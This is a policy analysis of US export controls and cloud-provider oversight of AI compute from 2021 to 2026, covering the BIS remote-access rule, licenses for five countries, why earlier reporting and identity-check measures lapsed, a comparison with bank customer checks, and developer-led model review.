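BIS describes the sites covered by the rule as "overseas data centers" in the summary, but as data centers "wherever located" in the background. Some early accounts adopted the broader description. Stan (2026) wrote in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that suppliers need a license for any data center, anywhere, that serves these customers above the threshold.

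The narrower reading is much more likely. A supplier needs a license only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and the export regulations define all three by reference to foreign countries. An American chip seller that delivers to a data center in Virginia does none of these. The data center doesn't either when it changes customers, because an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. BIS also says the rule is meant to control the use of computing power in "foreign data centers," and its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions data centers "in third countries." The words "wherever located" can mean that allied countries get no exemption.

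How BIS would treat linked sites is somewhat unclear. If a provider connects a data center in Virginia to one in Singapore, BIS might count the American machines when deciding whether the Singapore site is over the limit. If it did, a company with 500 H100s at each site would need a license for the chips in Singapore.

The 2024 proposal had nearly the opposite coverage.

| | Reporting proposal of January 2024 | Section 744.24 |
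|---|---|---|
| Data centers in the United States | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Foreign branches of American companies | Covered | Covered |
| Foreign subsidiaries of American companies | Not covered as US providers | Covered |
| Foreign companies' own data centers | Not covered | Covered if they use controlled chips |
| Customers | Foreign persons from any country | Companies from embargoed countries and Macau |
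| Size | For the department to set later | More than 12 million TPP |
| Consequence | A report, after which training could go ahead | A license before the chips arrive or change use |

As a result, a Chinese laboratory might rent 50,000 H100s in Virginia, even though renting 800 in Malaysia would require somebody to obtain a license. The American provider would not need a license under section 744.24 or have to report the training run, but it would still have to avoid assisting weapons or military intelligence work. Officials can subpoena a provider in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, but they would first need a reason to suspect the customer. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap, because it would apply to the use of a chip rather than its movement.

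### The five countries

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries "higher-than-normal." The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to Stan. These are the only regular reports in the main parts of the rule. They cover chip shipments, so BIS would not learn about a customer's training run from them.

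The exemption puts local providers at a disadvantage. A Malaysian cloud company needs a license to buy chips for Malaysian hospitals, while an American competitor in Malaysia can receive the same chips without one. But the American company is still subject to section 744.24. After May 2025, the provider in the earlier example could have rented all 100,000 H100s at its Malaysian site to a Chinese company. It now needs a license before it rents out more than 760.

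BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might restrict imports from them, require more licenses, downgrade their status under the export rules or add the companies involved to the Entity List. These threats give governments a reason to supervise their own data centers. They also resemble the diplomatic pressure that the Trump administration criticized in the Diffusion Rule, although they affect far fewer countries.

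### The events before the rule

Work on the rule began before the scandal that later surrounded it. In August 2026 the government was already considering limits on remote use, according to Wang's *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (2026). Wang expected more compliance work for cloud providers and data centers in Southeast Asia. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

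Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned days before the rule came out, after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, helped send some of them to China. Johnson cited reports that Alice Huang had helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reported that Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on November 23. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that he told a Senate hearing on December 3 that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

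In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The August report shows that the idea predates the scandal, so the scandal more plausibly explains the rule's timing than its origin. The scandal may also have affected who wrote the rule. BIS announced that officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy at the White House, had directed the work and written the text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This suggests that the White House wanted the rule badly enough to take the drafting away from the agency that has to enforce it.

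### Doubts about enforcement and first responses

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objected that BIS had not published evidence for each of the five countries. Singapore is a center for distributing technology, and Malaysia and Thailand have complex electronics industries, but neither fact shows that a country tolerates smuggling. The site also questioned how much of the problem new licenses would solve if the government could instead enforce existing rules better, and asked how officials would measure success.

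The second question is harder for BIS. If Megaspeed did send chips to China, the existing controls already prohibited it, and a company willing to break one license requirement may break another. The case for the new rule is stronger for remote access, which was mostly lawful before November. Many large cloud companies will stop such rentals because the law has changed. An operator that wants to keep a Chinese customer can still use a shell company or understate the number of chips. Inspectors who visit the building can notice when smuggled chips are missing from a rack, but remote access leaves every machine where it should be.

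Much also depends on how strictly the administration wants to treat China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, considers two approaches: making controls part of wider bargaining with Beijing, or robustly enforcing the limits on chips and computing power. Rhodium thinks a path between them is more likely. Case-by-case review would suit any of these policies, because officials could approve many licenses or hardly any without changing the text.

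In early advice to industry, Morrison Foerster said some of the changes went beyond what companies had expected, and it told data center operators to review their customer checks, contracts and exposure to enforcement. It also suggested raising the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites with BIS, which is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. When the comment period closes, data centers with existing Chinese customers will have 29 days left to get their licenses.

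## Why the measures did not last: the explanations compared

Six measures between 2021 and 2026 dealt with cloud providers or the large clusters they own. Only the newest requires anything of the providers today.

| Measure | Legal basis | Who had to act | What they had to do | Trigger | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (January 2021) | IEEPA, cyber emergency | Commerce Department, then cloud providers | Check customers' identity | A foreign customer's account | Still in place, but without a binding rule |
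| Executive Order 14110, cloud clauses (October 2023) | IEEPA, cyber emergency | Commerce Department, then providers and foreign resellers | Report foreign customers' training runs | 10^26 operations on a very large cluster, as an interim test | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Proposed rule (January 2024) | Both orders | Providers and foreign resellers | Both of the above | Any foreign account; for reports, a size the department never set | Never final |
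| Proposed rule (September 2024) | Defense Production Act | Developers and cluster owners | Report on themselves each quarter | 10^26 operations or a very large cluster | Never final |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Export Control Reform Act | Chip suppliers and data centers | Get licenses, secure sites, refuse some training | Advanced chips; for training, 10^26 operations | Binding but never enforced |
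| Section 744.24 (November 2026) | Export Control Reform Act | Chip suppliers and data centers | Get a license | More than 12 million TPP for companies from embargoed countries or Macau | In effect |

Five explanations each fit part of this record, but they are hard to separate because a single change of president stopped four of the measures within four months.

### Reliance on executive action

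Biden's order is the best evidence for this explanation. It created the plan for training reports, and Trump canceled it with his own order 448 days later. Congress had passed no law that would have kept the requirement in place.

The chip export controls are also executive action, but they have lasted since October 2022. Morrison Foerster describes a steady expansion since then, "albeit in fits and starts," under presidents of both parties. These controls have firmer legal support than Biden's order because the 2018 act gives the government a standing power over exports, while IEEPA powers depend on an emergency that the president has to renew every year. But the Diffusion Rule rested on the same act and still did not last.

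The 2021 order is an odder case. It has outlived two changes of president, yet in almost six years it has not required any provider to check a customer. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025), which renewed the cyber emergency that March, still lists the order among the steps taken and records that Trump had revoked Biden's order. The White House named the 2021 order again when it renewed the emergency in March 2026. The order may have lasted partly because no president has had to defend it against companies that were paying to comply.

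Executive action therefore explains why it was easy to end these measures, but not why a president would want to.

### Slowness and lateness

The department took 1,105 days to turn the 2021 order into a proposal, about six times the 180 days Trump had allowed. Part of the delay may have been organizational, since the Bureau of Industry and Security says the program responsible for the proposal became part of its work only in 2022, after the first request for comments. If the department had met its July 2021 deadline, identity checks could have been in force before Biden signed his AI order.

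The proposal to require training reports came much faster, 91 days after Biden's order. After comments closed in April 2024, the department had 266 days before Biden left office. It spent part of that time writing the Diffusion Rule, which was longer and more complicated, so a shortage of time can't be the whole reason it left the earlier rule unfinished.

Acting quickly did not guarantee that a measure would last either. BIS made the Diffusion Rule binding without proposing it first, and the rule still failed. Its supporters can argue that it came too late. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives May 15, 2025, as the general deadline for companies to comply. That was 115 days into the new administration, so Trump's officials could drop the rule before it had changed how most companies did business. If BIS had issued it a year earlier,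 some data centers would already have paid for guards, audits and secure networks to win approved status, and they might have fought to keep the rule.

A rule published one day after the Diffusion Rule counts against this explanation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) appeared on January 16, four days before the inauguration. It requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips they make for other companies are controlled data-center chips, unless they can show otherwise. Trump's officials kept the rule and made the presumption harder to overcome in November 2026.

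Trump signed the 2021 order even later in his term, on his last full day in office. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition dismissed it as "a hunch made on the penultimate day of the last Administration," but Biden kept it. New presidents seem willing to keep late measures they agree with.

### Opposition from companies and allies

Opposition clearly helped end the Diffusion Rule. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the rule's approach "poorly calibrated" and complained that it covered mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster they went into (SIA, 2025). National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) reported that AI infrastructure companies with projects in Malaysia, Brazil and India had also lobbied against the rule. Friendly countries, including Israel and Iceland, were outside the favored group and had no clear way to join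 it. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, it repeated both the business and the diplomatic complaints.

The same article expected these interests to limit later measures. It suggested that BIS might not be able to restrict Southeast Asia very much before chipmakers and large cloud companies objected. Eighteen months later, BIS required licenses for chips going to four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

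That outcome makes it hard to argue that industry can veto a control. But BIS largely spared American companies from the new country requirement, which gave some of the most influential critics less reason to fight it. On this evidence, opposition has affected who bears the burden of controls more than whether they are imposed.

The number of objections is a poor guide to why a measure did not last. The January 2024 proposal drew about seven times as many comments as the Diffusion Rule, but the department never responded to them with a final rule or a withdrawal, so outsiders cannot tell how much the comments influenced the department.

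### A cyber power used for AI

Biden's order used an emergency about hacking to collect information on AI training, which limited the duty to models that could help hackers.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition raised another legal problem. IEEPA expressly forbids the president to regulate, "directly or indirectly," the movement of information across borders. In 2020 a federal judge blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of this exclusion. The department could have answered that regulating the rental of machines is quite different from banning a video app. But a customer who rents machines abroad also sends data to them and takes a finished model back, so the coalition's argument had some merit, although it never reached a court.

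The evidence against this explanation is stronger. The identity checks in the 2021 order were meant to catch hackers, so they fit the cyber emergency, yet they never took effect. The September 2024 proposal relied on the Defense Production Act and the Diffusion Rule relied on export law, so neither had this mismatch, and both failed too. The mismatch would have made the training reports less useful and easier to challenge, but there is little sign that it ended them.

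### The difficulty of seeing what customers train

The draft training reports of January 2024 support this explanation, since the trade associations objected that providers could not look inside their customers' work.

In October 2023, BIS wrote that it was concerned China might use rented computing power to undermine the chip controls, and that it was still considering how to respond, according to the National Law Review article. The response it chose three years later, Section 744.24, mostly avoids the difficulty because it depends on where the customer is headquartered and the amount of computing power. A provider needs to know what the customer is running only if it wants to use the exception for recommender systems.

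The identity checks are again evidence against the explanation that providers had too little visibility into training, because a provider can ask for a certificate of incorporation without knowing anything about training. The September 2024 proposal also avoided this problem, because it asked developers about their own models. If poor visibility had been the main obstacle, these two measures should have had the best chance of success, but neither lasted.

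None of the five explanations accounts very well for the identity checks. The checks rested on an order that both presidents kept, under a suitable law, and providers could have carried them out. Slowness explains why Biden's department didn't finish them, but not why Trump's department, after almost two years, has not published a final rule to carry out Trump's own order. Most likely, no senior official wanted the checks badly enough to impose their cost on American companies, though this is inferred only from officials' silence.

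One pattern is also relevant to all five explanations. The export controls that lasted have mainly concerned China and countries from which chips might reach it, whereas the measures that failed would have affected customers or buyers almost everywhere, including in allied countries.

### What happened with banks

American banks already have to verify their customers' identities, as Trump wanted to require of cloud providers in 2021, but that duty took more than thirty years to develop.

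| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Congress passes the Bank Secrecy Act, which lets the Treasury require records and reports from banks. The Treasury sets the threshold for reporting cash transactions at $10,000. |
| 1985 | The Bank of Boston pleads guilty to leaving $1.2 billion in transfers unreported. Other banks start to take the reports more seriously. |
| 1986 | Congress makes money laundering a crime in itself. |
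| 1992 | Congress protects banks from lawsuits over reports of suspicious customers. |
| 1998–1999 | Regulators propose "Know Your Customer" rules, receive more than 200,000 comments, nearly all hostile, and withdraw them. |
| 2001 | After the September 11 attacks, Congress orders the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying bank customers. |
| 2003 | Banks must have written customer identification programs. |
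| 2018 | Banks must also identify the people who own 25% or more of a company that opens an account, or who control it. |

The 1998 proposal to make banks identify their customers and monitor their normal transactions is the closest parallel to the cloud rule of January 2024. It drew similar complaints about privacy and cost, and it too failed. Less than five years later, banks had to comply with a narrower version because Congress had ordered it after the September 11 attacks. By this standard, a cloud rule that is unfinished after six years isn't unusually slow.

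A statute does not guarantee that a reporting requirement will last, either. In 2021 Congress required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, which would have helped banks and cloud providers identify who was behind shell companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. The Commerce Department took a similar approach two months later when it set aside the Diffusion Rule.

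The checks also take a lot of time and staff. A 2022 survey cited by the coalition found that banks took between 31 and 210 days to complete a customer review. Almost all of them employed between 500 and 3,000 people full time on this work, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. A bank with 1,000 employees doing 3,000 reviews a month would complete three per employee each month, whereas the Commerce Department allowed 20 minutes for each cloud customer. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for these reviews and benefits if banks think the reviews are slow, so its figures may be high, but the gap is still very large.

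Banks have a legal duty to know their customers, but this system fails regularly, as it did at Danske Bank and TD Bank. About €200 billion passed through Danske Bank's Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015, much of it for foreign customers who hid behind shell companies. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving some $18 trillion of transactions unmonitored over six years.

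### Where the likeness breaks down

Egan and Heim modeled their 2023 proposal for cloud providers on the checks banks run on their customers. Blue and Shankar saw the banks as a warning because of their very high rate of false alarms, though they also thought regular cooperation between banks and the police had improved the system considerably. The coalition doubted that the comparison was useful at all, and noted that three years of work on the cloud rule had produced no evidence for it.

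The comparison between cloud providers and banks fails first because a cloud provider sees less of the relevant activity. A bank's records show who paid whom, how much and when, and those payments are the conduct investigators care about. A cloud provider's records show which chips a customer used and for how many hours, but the training officials want to know about happens inside the customer's software.

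The law also treats banks and cloud providers differently. Congress requires banks to report certain customers and protects them from lawsuits when they do. The Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud providers from giving customer records to the government, and it lets customers sue over violations. Banks also need a charter to operate, and examiners inspect them routinely, while anyone with servers can start a cloud company.

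Bank customers also find it harder than cloud customers to avoid checks by switching to a foreign competitor. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, so a customer who turns to a foreign bank will face similar checks. Cloud providers have no such body. Blue and Shankar feared that American checks would push customers toward Chinese clouds, much as sanctions had led Russia and China to build alternatives to SWIFT, the main messaging system for international payments.

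Banks file roughly 20 million reports a year on cash transactions alone, far more than anyone can investigate, whereas a duty limited to the largest training runs would have produced a handful. The comparison with banks therefore gives more reason to doubt the broad identity checks, which would have covered every free trial, than a narrow duty to report very large rentals.

### Oversight moves to the developers

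By late 2026 the federal government was getting most of its information about advanced American models from the companies that build them. The change began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities.

The administration's response was erratic. Trump first delayed an order that would have set up voluntary reporting on new models, because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On June 2 he signed a slimmer version that ruled out mandatory licensing. It provided for a clearinghouse on software vulnerabilities and a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced models with the government for review. The legal website Just Security argued that Trump could not have made any of this compulsory without a supporting statute.

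The Commerce Department soon showed how much it could do under existing law. On June 12 it placed Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls, and the company had to withdraw them until July. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request and waited for official approval before a wider launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the program "voluntary" in name only and considers Biden's 2023 requirements small by comparison. The center is a critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its view, since a developer that has watched the government take a competitor's product off the market will think carefully before refusing a request.

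The framework is secret. The administration reportedly completed it in August but declined to publish it. In a September 9 letter to Trump, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for its release. Outsiders could at least read and criticize the 2024 reporting rule.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

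Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that under the accord, each company had agreed to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards should follow by January 31, 2027. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

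### Whether providers are still necessary

Developers know much more about AI training than cloud providers do. A developer knows how many operations a training run took, what data went into it and what the model did in tests, while a provider would have had to guess or ask. The government can also learn more by testing a model directly than from any count of chips. Reports from providers would now add fairly little about the few American companies that build the most powerful models.

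They would still add an independent check. Imagine that a developer tells officials its largest training run took 2 × 10^25 operations, while its provider's bills show 60,000 H100s rented for 90 days. At 40% utilization those chips would have performed about:

60,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10^26 operations

That is nine times the declared run, while Egan and Heim consider two to four times normal once tests and experiments are included. The discrepancy would not prove that the developer had lied, because the chips might have been used to serve customers, but it would give an auditor a specific question to ask.

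The accord does not create this check. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers, did not sign it, and Google signed only as a developer. When Google trains models in its own data centers, no outside provider has records to compare with Google's.

Oversight of developers is weakest for the customers the earlier measures were designed to find. None of the six signers is foreign. Reviewing models before release also misses models that are never released, and a laboratory that trains a model for an army or an intelligence service may never announce it. For such a customer, the company that rents out the chips may be the only one within reach of American law that knows about the work. The coalition made a related point when it opposed the 2024 rule, arguing that a rented server was less dangerous than a hacker's own computer because the provider controls the machine and can watch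 for abuse.

The administration evidently still finds cloud providers useful, since BIS issued the remote access rule seven weeks after the accord. The administration now asks American developers about their own models and makes data centers abroad get permission to serve large Chinese customers. Neither arrangement covers a French or Saudi company that rents 100,000 H100s in Virginia to train a model. Biden's order was meant to make the company's cloud provider report such a training run, and no federal measure has replaced it.
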